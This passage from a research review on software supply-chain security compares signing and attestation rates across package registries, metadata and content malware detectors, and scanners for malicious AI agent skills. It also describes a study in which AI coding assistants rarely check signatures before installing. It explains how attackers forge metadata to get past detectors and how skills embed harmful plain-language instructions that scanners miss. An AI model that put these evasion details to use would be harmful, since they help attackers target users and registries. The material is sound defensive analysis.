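| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central was the only one of the four that required signatures. Docker Hub had a perfect score because its signing tool doesn't let anyone upload a bad signature. On Maven Central and PyPI, problems with public keys accounted for more than 99% of failures. Some of these signatures may have been valid when they were made, since the team counted a key as expired if it had lapsed by the time of measurement. But 16.8% of the Maven Central files with expired keys were signed after the key expired.

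Registry policies affected signing more than news of attacks did. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its site that encouraged signing, and signing there fell. PyPI dropped the old signatures altogether in May 2023. The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, one of the largest supply-chain attacks on record, had no discernible effect on signing in any of the four registries.

Attestations avoid most of the old problems with keys, and their use is growing. The share of files that reached PyPI through trusted publishing rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing and that 17% of uploads in 2025 had an attestation. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), by the security firm that helped design the system, gave a figure of just over 19,000 projects a year earlier.

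Santos-Grueiro looked at npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024 and found provenance on 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of a roughly random selection. Solarin and colleagues checked only the latest version of every package and found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. Most of the gap probably comes from the many packages that nobody has updated since attestations became available.

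### Whether being signed predicts anything

No study seems to have compared how often signed and unsigned packages are malicious. The large studies of security habits don't answer this question either. Scorecard's Signed-Releases check was inconclusive for 97.7% of the npm repositories that Zahan and Williams examined in 2025. They left it out of their analysis because it looks at releases on GitHub, while most developers release through the package registry.

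npm signs every release with its own key, and Maven Central requires signatures from everyone, so the presence of a signature on either registry does almost nothing to separate good packages from bad ones. When an attestation is rare, its absence is weak evidence, as is a missing security policy. Since 83% of PyPI uploads have no attestation, lacking one raises the odds that an upload is malicious by at most about 20%.

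Having an attestation could be more informative than lacking one. If, say, 3% of malicious uploads had one, against 17% of ordinary uploads, an attestation would cut the odds that an upload is malicious by a factor of more than five. Nobody has measured the actual share of malicious uploads with attestations, and it would probably rise if users began to insist on them, because a malicious author can easily get one.

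In Santos-Grueiro's data, 17.5% of the 1,654 established npm packages that attackers had taken over since April 2023 had provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack, compared with 25.9% and 51.4% in the samples of active packages. The lower rate might mean that projects with verified origins are harder to hijack, but this comparison can't settle the question. Two campaigns account for about half of the 17.5%, and allowing for such clusters gives a range of 6.5% to 43.9%. Some of the attacks also date from 2023, when npm had only just introduced provenance.

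Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because early adopters of attestations aren't typical projects. On npm, they must build on a supported cloud service from a public repository, which excludes anyone who publishes from a laptop. Popular packages adopt provenance about twice as often as others. Schorlemmer and colleagues found a similar split under older signing systems. Outside Maven Central, a package with one signed file was about 40 times as likely as the average package to have its later files signed.

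Solarin and colleagues' rebuilding experiment shows how much this selection can matter. They rebuilt the attested packages twice, once from the commit named in the attestation and once from a commit they worked out from other clues. The percentages below are derived from their results and count every package in the sample, including those whose rebuild never finished.

| Registry | Packages without an attestation that passed | Attested packages that passed, ignoring the attestation | Attested packages that passed, using it |
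|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 27% | 51% | 53% |
| PyPI | 32% | 72% | 75% |
| RubyGems | 56% | 73% | 72% |
| crates.io | 65% | 83% | 84% |

On npm, attested packages passed about twice as often as other packages, but only 1.5 percentage points of that lead came from the information in the attestation. The rest came from how the adopting projects build and release their software. A study that found less malware among attested packages would have the same problem, since careful teams might both adopt attestations and attract fewer attacks.

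Attestations may also become less associated with careful teams. Projects that use trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub script now get attestations automatically, so an attestation increasingly shows which script a developer used. The EuroPython talk *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (July 2026) asked whether users can rely on the green checkmark at all.

### Whether coding assistants look before they install

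An attestation protects users only if a person or program checks it. For both agent extensions and ordinary packages, the checker may be an AI coding assistant, since assistants now choose and install software themselves. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether they look at such signals first. Shan fixed the hypothesis, projects and analysis in a time-stamped deposit before the first trial.

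Shan picked six open-source research projects by a random draw with screening rules, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing, and made nine copies of each:

- one unmodified copy, as a control
- four copies with one valid signal each: a signed release, a build attestation, a list of the software's components, or a file naming the project's official channels
- two copies with a signature or attestation from the wrong signer
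- one copy with all four valid signals
- one copy in which the project's own metadata contained contradictions

In each trial, an assistant had to install one copy in an isolated container. Half the trials required approval before each command, which a script always granted. Shan scored the assistants from the container's logs of opened files and executed commands, ignoring what they claimed to have done. The registered study had 1,920 trials on three models, and a smaller supplement used three more capable models.

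| Model | Trials | Opened a signal before deciding | Ran a verification command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 (supplement) | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the registered trials, assistants opened a signal in 8 of the 1,344 trials that had one to find and in none of the 384 control trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). They opened build attestations most often, in 4 of 192 trials. No assistant ran a verification command, so none could have found that a signature came from the wrong signer. Requiring approval made no measurable difference either (3 of 960 trials with it, 6 of 960 without).

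The design may somewhat exaggerate the neglect. The containers had no network access, so the assistants couldn't consult Sigstore's public log. The signatures covered an archive of the source code, but the assistants installed from an unpacked copy, so checking a signature would have revealed little about the files they were about to run. The sample of six research projects was also narrow, and every case in which an assistant opened a signal came from two of them. Still, the assistants rarely opened the signal files, which they could have done without network access.

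Shan concludes that the program that runs the model should verify packages itself instead of leaving the decision to the model. A stronger model didn't help in these trials. Claude Fable 5 cost about a dollar per trial, ten times as much as Claude Sonnet 5, and never opened a signal.

### Signing skills and MCP servers

A local MCP server that its developer publishes on npm or PyPI can have the same kind of attestation as any other package there. With a remote server, the user has no file to check. A secure connection can confirm who operates the server, but these signing systems don't show which code it is running.

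Skills are further behind. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenClaw's marketplace required no signature, formal review or declaration of what a skill needs to access. Kapner found that Claude Code plugins have no central code signing.

Build attestations also suit skills less well than packages. They mainly connect a finished file to its source code, but many skills go straight from a GitHub folder to the user's machine with no build in between. A signature could still show who approved the files. The nearest precedent is Hugging Face, where developers can sign individual commits. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that hardly any did. Signing commits also leaves gaps, because a project can mix signed and unsigned changes.

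MCPShield, one of the tools Bhardwaj surveys, stores a digest of each MCP server's configuration in a lockfile, a record of exactly what the user installed, so that it can detect unauthorised changes. This needs no cooperation from the developer, but it doesn't show who made the server or whether the recorded version was safe.

Bhardwaj's own tool, SkillFortify, leaves signing to a later version, although its lockfile already has fields for attestations. It also gives each skill a trust score that includes whether the author signed it. Bhardwaj proves that additional positive evidence never lowers this score. Signing a malicious skill can therefore raise its score but never lower it, so the score needs other evidence to distinguish malicious signers from honest ones.

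## The view that malicious packages look different from the outside

Dishonest publishers can sign packages just as honest ones can, so some researchers look for signs of haste instead. They reason that most malware in package registries is new and disposable. An attacker who expects the registry to delete a package within days has little reason to write a long description, keep a source repository or find a second maintainer. The researchers therefore expect the package to have sparse metadata, which is the registry's record of its name, authors, description, links, dependencies and release dates.

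There is some evidence that malicious packages look different from the outside. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (Sejfia and Schäfer, 2022) draws on npm's archive of 643 malicious versions detected up to July 2021. Only 63 were malicious versions of otherwise honest packages. A typical package published only to carry malware was mogodb, whose name catches people who mistype mongodb, a popular package. Its publisher released two versions within a millisecond of each other, and npm removed them a few minutes later.

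*Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) repeats the argument as a reason to write detection rules from metadata. It says malicious packages may have minimal, fake or no author information, while legitimate ones usually name a valid author. Most of the measurements are older and describe malware from 2023 or earlier.

### How thin malicious packages were

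The largest comparison, *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2024), covers about 50,000 legitimate packages and 988 malicious ones from npm, PyPI and RubyGems.

| Trait | Malicious packages | Legitimate packages |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 37% have none, and 80% have fewer than 40 words | Longer, in popular and randomly chosen packages alike |
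| Authors and maintainers | Nearly half list nobody, and about 80% list at most one person | 80% of randomly chosen packages list two or more |
| Link to a homepage or repository | 29.6% have one | About 91% have one |
| Dependencies | Nearly 60% have none, and about 80% have fewer than three | 80% have more than ten |

A link was missing from 70% of the malicious packages, compared with 9% of the others. Some links were careless fakes, such as Google's home page or example.com.

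Zhou and colleagues then trained eight kinds of classifier on the metadata of npm packages. The best, a random forest, classified 92.8% of the test packages correctly. It detected 87.9% of the malicious ones with a precision of 96.4%. Classifiers trained only on the functions in a package's source code reached 91.3% accuracy at best, and those trained only on its behaviour during installation reached 85.3%. Combining all three kinds of information raised the best accuracy to 97.0%.

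The team didn't test which metadata fields accounted for the result. Its classifiers processed the metadata as text, so they could have learned to recognize the wording of particular campaigns as well as sparse metadata in general.

*A Machine Learning-Based Approach For Detecting Malicious PyPI Packages* (Samaana, Costa and colleagues, 2024) ranked its features and compared 138 malicious PyPI packages with 5,193 popular ones. Of the malicious packages, 46% had a valid author email, compared with 87% of the popular ones, and 20% had a valid homepage or repository, compared with 73%. Licence information was inconsistent in 66% of malicious packages and 1% of popular ones.

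Their classifier used eight features, one of which was the text of suspicious lines of code. The researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time to measure how much the classifier's performance dropped. Suspicious web addresses, licence problems, the author's email and a bare-minimum configuration file were among the most important, along with long strings and certain function calls. The code text alone caught 67% of malicious packages, the other seven features caught 55%, and all eight together caught 82%. Metadata therefore helped, but much of this detector's success came from analysing code.

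### Install scripts, expired domains and idle maintainers

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) examines the metadata of 1.63 million npm packages for warning signs. It focuses on packages that attackers could use or take over, so only some of its six signals are relevant to whether a package is already malicious.

Install scripts distinguish malicious packages far better than a missing link or author email does. npm runs these commands automatically while installing a package, so an attacker can act before the user has opened any of the code. Of 3,635 malicious packages the team collected, 93.9% had an install script, compared with 2.2% of all packages, a likelihood ratio of about 43.

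Even so, the 2.2% of npm packages with install scripts came to 33,249 packages. The team searched the commands in those scripts for suspicious keywords and found 74 candidates, 11 of which were malicious. The 93.9% rate may also be unstable. Sejfia and Schäfer recorded install scripts in only 33 of the 95 malicious versions they discovered in the summer of 2021. An attacker who avoids install scripts can put the harmful code in the package's main module, where it runs when a program loads the package.

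The other signals mostly concern takeover. If the domain of a maintainer's email address has expired, anyone can buy it, receive the maintainer's email and reset the npm password, unless the account has two-factor authentication. Zahan and colleagues checked about 93,000 domains with a registrar's bulk search, which wrongly listed many as available, and then verified the results by hand. They found that the domains of 2,818 maintainers were for sale, which could have given buyers access to 8,494 packages.

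They also found that 58.7% of packages had not changed in two years, and 44.3% of maintainers had no package that had changed in that time. These signals are more useful to an attacker in combination. Among popular packages that nobody had updated for two years, 15 maintainer domains were for sale, and the accounts tied to those domains controlled 899 packages. A buyer should care about an expired domain because it is a sign that a package is exposed to attack, but the study does not show that packages with expired domains were more often malicious.

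Zahan and colleagues treat a large number of maintainers as a weakness because each account is another target, whereas on the thin-package view a small number is suspicious. Of the 470 developers they surveyed, more than half accepted expired domains, install scripts and lack of maintenance as weak links, but fewer than 20% accepted a high maintainer count.

The study's figures also imply that having a single maintainer is at most weak evidence that a package is malicious. The average npm package had 1.7 maintainers, but the top 1% averaged 32.4, which leaves an average of about 1.4 for the other 99%. If every package has at least one maintainer, more than half of all packages must have exactly one. Even if every malicious package had a single maintainer, the likelihood ratio would be below 2.

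### Traits that are easy and hard to fake

An attacker can write a better description in a minute, so researchers have tried to separate the traits attackers control from those they don't. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) credits MeMPtec, a 2024 npm detector, with the first systematic treatment of the problem.

MeMPtec counts a trait as hard to fake if its value can only move in one direction (monotonicity), as a package's age does, or if the people behind the package can't change the value themselves (restricted control), as with stars. It classes everything else as easy to fake, including the length of the description, the author's name and the presence of a repository link. Of MeMPtec's 57 features, 36 are easy to fake and 21 are hard.

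Its developers tested it on 3,232 malicious npm packages, first with an equal number of benign packages and then with ten times as many. The accuracy of their random forest was:

| Features used | Equal numbers | Ten benign per malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 11 features from earlier research | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| 36 easy to fake | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 21 hard to fake | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| All 57 | 99.9% | 99.97% |

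Dropping every easy feature therefore barely reduced performance. The developers then simulated forgery by replacing the malicious packages' values with values from benign packages, starting with the most important features. Accuracy fell sharply for classifiers that relied on easy features. One model with the full feature set still had 92.73% accuracy, down from 99.87%, after they had forged every feature.

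Monotonicity, however, only stops an attacker from lowering a value, and attackers usually want to raise it. A package's version count can only go up, but anybody can publish fifty versions in an afternoon. MeMPtec's own table lists the version count as easy to fake, although it fits the paper's definition of hard to fake. Age is hard to fake because nobody can speed it up, but an attacker can still upload a harmless package and wait.

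Age, stars and forks also take time to accumulate. MeMPtec's benign packages were still listed on npm, so they could be years old, while registries tend to remove malicious packages soon after upload. A classifier can separate these groups by age without learning anything useful for the day of upload, when every new package is zero days old and has no stars. This age difference may partly explain the high scores on hard features.

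Li and colleagues ran the newest forgery test. AgentGuard looks for package confusion, in which a malicious package has a name similar to that of a legitimate one. It compares the two packages' names, files, size, dependencies and code. It also uses metadata, some of it easy to forge, such as whether a repository link works, and some that the team considers robust, such as a package's age.

They tested the classifier on two datasets. NeupaneDB mostly contains publicly documented attacks, and ConfuDB contains harder cases sorted by security analysts. In the forged condition, the team changed all the easily forged metadata of the malicious packages to look benign. The table shows the share of malicious packages each version of the classifier caught before and after forgery.

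| Used alongside the name | NeupaneDB | ConfuDB |
|---|---|---|
| Easy metadata | 91% → 11% | 60% → 41% |
| Robust metadata | 90% → 90% | 53% → 53% |
| Easy and robust metadata | 91% → 73% | 60% → 45% |
| Robust metadata and package contents | 92% → 92% | 61% → 61% |
| Everything | 92% → 85% | 64% → 43% |

A detector that relied on easy metadata became nearly useless on the documented attacks. Among the versions that ignored package contents, leaving out the easy metadata lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.91 on NeupaneDB and from 0.77 to 0.74 on ConfuDB.

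Li and colleagues conclude that their full model has both the best ordinary performance and the best resistance to forgery, but their figures don't support the second claim. Under forgery, the version without easy-to-forge metadata did better than the full model on both datasets, and on ConfuDB it caught 61%, compared with 43% for the full model. The unchanged results in the table also follow from the design, because the experiment forged only the easy features. It assumes, without testing, that attackers can't fake the robust ones.

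### From test scores to real uploads

Most of these classifiers were tested on samples with a far higher share of malware than a registry receives. The percentages that Zhou and colleagues report for the random forest are consistent with a test set of 124 malicious and 141 legitimate packages, on which it missed 15 malicious packages and flagged four legitimate ones, a false alarm rate of 2.8%.

Real uploads contain much less malware. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Killing Two Birds with One Stone*, scanned 923,638 new versions on npm and PyPI and confirmed 1,482 as malicious (0.16%). Sejfia and Schäfer found 95 among 96,287 versions in one week (0.10%). *MalGuard* (2025) reports 113 among 64,348 PyPI uploads around the start of 2025 (0.18%). All three rates are minimums, since no detector finds everything.

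At a base rate of 0.16%, 100,000 uploads would include 160 malicious ones. The random forest would catch about 141 of them and wrongly flag about 2,800 harmless uploads. Its precision would fall from 96.4% to just under 5%. The false alarm rate is estimated from only four false alarms, so precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%.

The base rate is higher among new packages, where throwaway malware concentrates. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports 219 confirmed malicious packages among 8,249 new ones on PyPI in three months, or 2.7%. With the same error rates, the random forest's precision there would be about 46%. Its false alarm rate would probably be higher, however, because legitimate new packages also tend to have short descriptions and few dependencies.

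Registry staff have little time for false alarms. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and discontinued it two years later because of its false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (2025). PyPI maintainers suggested allowing 20 minutes a week for reviewing alerts. The paper's detector, set to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, raised 81 false alarms in 37 days and caught 92 malicious packages, 43% of the total. A false alarm rate of 2.8% on the same uploads would have produced about 60 false alarms a day.

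MeMPtec's reported error rates would give much higher precision. On the sample with ten benign packages per malicious one, its full random forest wrongly flagged about 0.02% of benign packages, which would still give a precision of nearly 90% at a base rate of 0.16%. It is less clear whether that false alarm rate would hold for new uploads, because the benign packages in the sample could be much older.

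Popular packages are unusually tidy, so using only them as the benign sample can make detection look easier than it is, as Samaana and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, licence mismatches were 66 times as common in malicious packages as in popular ones. But they cite an estimate that about 10% of all PyPI packages lack a clear licence. If those count as mismatches, the likelihood ratio drops from 66 to about 7.

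The team therefore ran a second test on 397 randomly chosen PyPI packages and 143 malicious ones that the classifier hadn't seen. It raised no false alarms and caught 105 of the malicious packages (73%). This is a better test, but zero false alarms in 397 packages is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.75%. At a base rate of 0.16%, precision could be as low as 14%. The 90% F1 score they report for this test also averages in the score for benign packages, which are easier to classify correctly.

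Sejfia and Schäfer directly measured how a detector's performance differs between the laboratory and the registry. Their detector, Amalfi, uses both code and metadata, such as network access, install scripts, and the time between versions (a median of 7 seconds for the malicious versions they found and 37 minutes for benign ones). They trained it on npm's 643 malicious versions and 1,147 benign versions of the same packages, then ran it on everything published on npm over one week. The results below are for its best classifier, a decision tree, combined with two filters, one that looked for copies of known malware and one that rebuilt packages from source.

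| Test | Malicious | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on the training set | – | – | 98% |
| First day on npm | 35 | 858 | 4% |
| Next six days | 47 | 78 | 38% |

The cross-validation figure is for the decision tree alone. On the first day there were too many alerts to read, so the researchers examined some and counted the rest as false, which makes the 4% figure too low. They then added that day's uploads to the training data, and false alarms fell from 3.7% of uploads to 0.15% the next day. The classifier needed ordinary packages to train on, and the original training set had hardly any. The tree kept all eleven features in the later days, but the researchers didn't report how well it would have done without the ones that are easy to change.

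Near-copies can also inflate test results. Attackers often publish the same malicious package under many names. If some copies land in the training set and others in the test set, the classifier scores higher by recognising packages it has already seen. Sejfia and Schäfer acknowledge that their training set contains clusters of similar samples. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates only if both name and version matched, which leaves renamed copies in. A campaign that reuses one author name or description would be especially easy for a metadata classifier to memorise.

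No study here measured how much this inflates metadata results, but an experiment on a different kind of malware detection gives some idea. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) covers classifiers that sort malware into families using images made from the files. With a random split, 17% to 18% of test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, and accuracy was 45%. Training on older samples and testing on newer ones cut the near-duplicates to 2.3% and accuracy to 21%. The newer malware itself also differed from the older samples, so duplicates explain only part of the drop.

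*Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) describes merging or deleting packages with identical archives or very similar code before splitting the data. Splitting by date as well would better match the task of a marketplace, which has to judge new uploads using older examples.

### Whether it is worth catching careless attackers

Zhou and colleagues report the strongest evidence for metadata but advise against relying on it heavily, warning that these traits would be "immediately invalid once the attackers become aware of them". Zhang and colleagues left metadata out of their detector because registries record different fields, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

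The usual reply is that a signal can be useful even if attackers can get around it. *ConfuGuard* (2025) concedes that attackers can circumvent metadata checks and aims to make their work harder. Some evidence suggests that many attackers don't try to get around such checks. More than a third of the malicious packages in the Zhou comparison had no description. Adding a description and a plausible link takes very little effort, so those attackers were either careless or saw no need. However, one of the collections used in that comparison goes back to 2015, so some of the attackers may have had few detectors to worry about.

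It is hard to say how many attackers publish packages that look different from the outside, because collections of known malware contain only the packages that were caught, and conspicuous packages are easier to catch. If detectors look for thin metadata and install scripts, the collections will fill up with packages that have both. The 38 malicious packages that Samaana and colleagues missed were copies of popular packages with a payload added. An attacker who copies a whole project gets a good description, a real homepage and a sensible list of dependencies without extra work.

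How a marketplace uses the signal also affects what an attacker gains by forging it. If packages with thin metadata get extra review and all others get the normal checks, an attacker who forges a full set of metadata avoids only the extra review. If the marketplace instead excuses suspicious packages because their metadata looks good, the same forgery can get a suspicious package cleared. ConfuGuard works partly in this second way. It uses 15 rules about metadata, such as whether a package has well-known maintainers, to clear packages with suspicious names. Li and colleagues report that this cut the false alarm rate of its underlying detector from 80% to 28%, which saves reviewers a lot of time. It also gives attackers a reason to forge the traits that the rules check for.

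## The view that the content must be inspected whatever its origin

A forged description or repository link can make an extension look better, but the harmful part has to be in its files or in something it downloads. Scanner makers and several research groups therefore treat origin as weak evidence. They recommend reading the code and instructions and watching what happens when they run. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the scanner maker Snyk, scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 as malicious. They warn that popularity is "not a safe proxy for security", because publishers can inflate download counts and many malicious skills were downloaded often before they were removed.

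Zhang and colleagues took a similar position on packages when they built their detector, Cerebro, on code alone. There is also a practical reason to inspect content. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) points out that skills can arrive as shared files with no author history or marketplace data, which leaves only the content to check.

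### Rules, language models and sandboxes

The simplest scanners use pattern rules, which search files for text that often appears in malware, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. VirusTotal similarly passes files to about seventy antivirus engines, which mostly look for known malware and known bad web addresses. Rules are fast, but many of the patterns they match also occur in legitimate software. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) collected 115,209 rules, kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable ones, and graded each by severity, with use of a standard system folder rated low and sending out environment variables rated high.

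A scanner can also give an extension's files to a language model and ask whether what they do fits the extension's stated purpose. The model can analyze instructions and code together, which rules can't, but it costs more and its answers depend heavily on the prompt.

Sandbox testing inspects a skill by running it and observing what it does, instead of reading its content. In the Truong-Le system, an AI agent opens a skill in an isolated environment, makes dummy inputs and tries the safe parts. If a step would expose real credentials or run an unknown program, the agent skips it and the system records the attempt. The system also logs processes, network connections and changed files. Liu, Chen and colleagues used a sandbox to confirm that the 157 skills they identified were malicious. A run that shows no malicious behavior doesn't prove that a skill is harmless, because the agent may not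 have reached the harmful step.

The Truong-Le team measured how much each kind of evidence improved detection on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. A language model given only a skill's contents had an F1 score of 0.70. Sandbox evidence raised this to 0.85, and rule matches raised it to 0.89. The full system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the 60 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 8%. At that rate, on a marketplace where 0.16% of skills are malicious, about 98 of every 100 alarms would be false.

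### Capability and intent in npm packages

The largest comparison of content detectors is *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It tested 11 tools, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. It attributes its results to the fact that malicious and harmless packages call the same system functions. The function that starts a build script can also open a reverse shell, so code shows what a package can do more clearly than what its author intends.

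The last column of the table below gives precision estimated from the study's results, assuming that 0.16% of uploads are malicious, as in the earlier examples.

| Detector | How it works | Malicious caught | Harmless flagged | Precision at a 0.16% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags any sensitive function | 98.7% | 85.5% | 0.2% |
| GuardDog | Rules that also trace where data goes | 89.9% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
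| GENIE | Strict rules about data flow | 46.1% | 0.1% | 43% |
| SAP, decision tree | Machine learning on file statistics | 65.6% | 0.07% | 61% |
| Cerebro | Machine learning on sequences of behaviour | 58.8% | 0.4% | 19% |
| SocketAI | Language model that reads the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% | 9% |
| IntelGuard | Language model given similar known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% | 9% |

Packj treats the ability to do harm as evidence of malice, and flags most of the popular packages on npm. GENIE flags a package only if it sends several pieces of system information to the same web address, and misses more than half of the malware. IntelGuard has the best overall score in the study, yet about ten of every eleven alarms it raised on real uploads would be false. IntelGuard's precision might be somewhat better in practice, because popular packages tend to be large and set off more false alarms than ordinary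 ones.

SocketAI and IntelGuard use the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard catches more than twice as much malware. It retrieves examples from a library built on more than 8,000 threat reports for the model to compare with the package. SocketAI has no such library and asks the model to challenge its own suspicions, which lowers many correct scores. IntelGuard's lead may be inflated if its library describes malware that is also in the test set. The test may also favour GuardDog, because the experts who checked the labels looked mainly at places that GuardDog and OSSGadget, another tested scanner, had marked.

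Several detectors also became less effective over time. The SAP decision tree caught 87% of malware from 2021 but 39% from 2023, when malicious packages had become simpler and looked more like ordinary code. The detector, which had 61% precision, would therefore need regular retraining.

Combining detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Flagging every package that either GuardDog or Packj flags catches 665 more malicious packages than GuardDog alone but adds 6,015 false alarms. Flagging only packages that two strong detectors, GuardDog and IntelGuard, both flag still catches 86% of the malware and cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4%. On real uploads, that would give a precision of about 26%, so about three in four flagged packages would be harmless.

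### Why tools made for code miss instructions

GuardDog caught 89.9% of malicious npm packages but only 15.4% of malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. One reason is that more than 90% of GuardDog's npm detections come from two rules, for install scripts and suspicious web addresses, and skills have no npm install script.

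A skill can do harm through instructions written in ordinary language, so there may be no malicious program to find. A rule that flagged requests to send files would also flag every legitimate skill that emails reports, because whether such a request is harmful depends on what the user wanted.

Tools made to catch hostile prompts tend to flag harmless skills too, because they look for text that tries to give a model instructions, and skills consist of instructions. One such tool, Attention Tracker, flagged all 4,000 harmless skills in MalSkillBench. Combining code scanners with prompt scanners didn't help, because neither checks whether a skill's code and instructions fit the task it advertises.

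*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on 91 malicious and 50 harmless skills. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless ones.

| Scanner | Malicious flagged (of 91) | Harmless flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, rules only | 26 | 5 |
| Regex rules (text patterns) | 31 | 7 |
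| Language-model scanner from Liu, Chen and colleagues | 44 | 3 |
| Language-model scanner from Liu, Wang and colleagues | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own language-model judge | 80 | 2 |

The judge's measured lead probably overstates its advantage. The people who built the attacks also wrote its prompt, partly from their own analysis of plausible attacks, and the two older language-model scanners caught only about half of the attacks. Two false alarms in 50 are also consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

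VirusTotal's zero on AgentTrap should also be interpreted with caution. In MalSkillBench, VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 that researchers had collected from real marketplaces. Of those 703 skills, 609 lead the user or agent to install malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of them. It caught 7% to 17% of the skills in three other common categories, such as credential theft. Two accounts published 81% of the 703. VirusTotal is therefore good at finding known malware that a few publishers reuse many times, but poor at finding new attacks written in plain language, which make up most of AgentTrap.

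### Where ClawHub's scanners disagree

In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 public skills, collected on 31 May 2026. The scanners were VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, and a static analyser that applies pattern rules. SkillSpector combines rules with a language model to look for risky instructions and excessive permissions.

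ClawHub has its own automated review, called ClawScan. A language model, almost always GPT-5.5, takes the scanner results and the skill's origin, metadata and moderation record as input and produces a verdict. For each verdict, the table shows the share of skills that each scanner flagged.

| Scanner | All skills (67,453) | Clean (41,743) | Suspicious (25,504) | Malicious (206) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
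| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills scanned. For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one of the two flagged. The result was 6.5% for VirusTotal and static analysis, 9.4% for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and 10.4% for static analysis and SkillSpector.

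Some of this disagreement arises because some scanners flagged far more skills than others. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and static analysis flagged 4,434, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged everything that static analysis did. It flagged 79% of those skills. The low overlap between VirusTotal and static analysis is stronger evidence of disagreement, because they flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common.

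A SkillSpector flag is a poor sign of malice. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills but only 7% of those with a malicious verdict, so by ClawHub's verdicts a flagged skill is less likely to be malicious than an unflagged one. SkillSpector's warnings describe what a skill could do to its user, and Koc and colleagues say they are not accusations. VirusTotal did much better, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, although only 2.9% of the skills it flagged had a malicious verdict. These figures measure agreement with ClawScan, which saw the scanner results before deciding, and the dataset has no human labels.

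*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's three scanners with human judges. In June 2026 the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. Two security specialists, who couldn't see the scanner results, judged 180 skills and decided that 69 needed a warning. The scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills that needed one, after weighting the sample to represent the 276 skills it was drawn from. The specialists' standard was broader than malice. All 276 skills had files that still matched an archive from March, so the rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

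Results for a single scanner also vary enormously from one test to another. These are for Cisco's Skill Scanner without its optional language model:

| Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| MalSkillBench | 35.6% of 3,944 | 384 of 4,000 |
| AgentTrap | 26 of 91 | 5 of 50 |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) | 2.5% | 1.1% |

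The settings differed, but so did the malicious skills, and a vendor's single accuracy figure can't show this range. Some malicious skills on public marketplaces pass the scanners. In a sample of 65 malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues reviewed, SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10.

Snyk's most serious alerts covered 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and none of the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh. These figures look better, but the high detection rate was almost guaranteed, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found the malicious skills by reviewing ones their detectors had flagged.

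### When the same capability is legitimate

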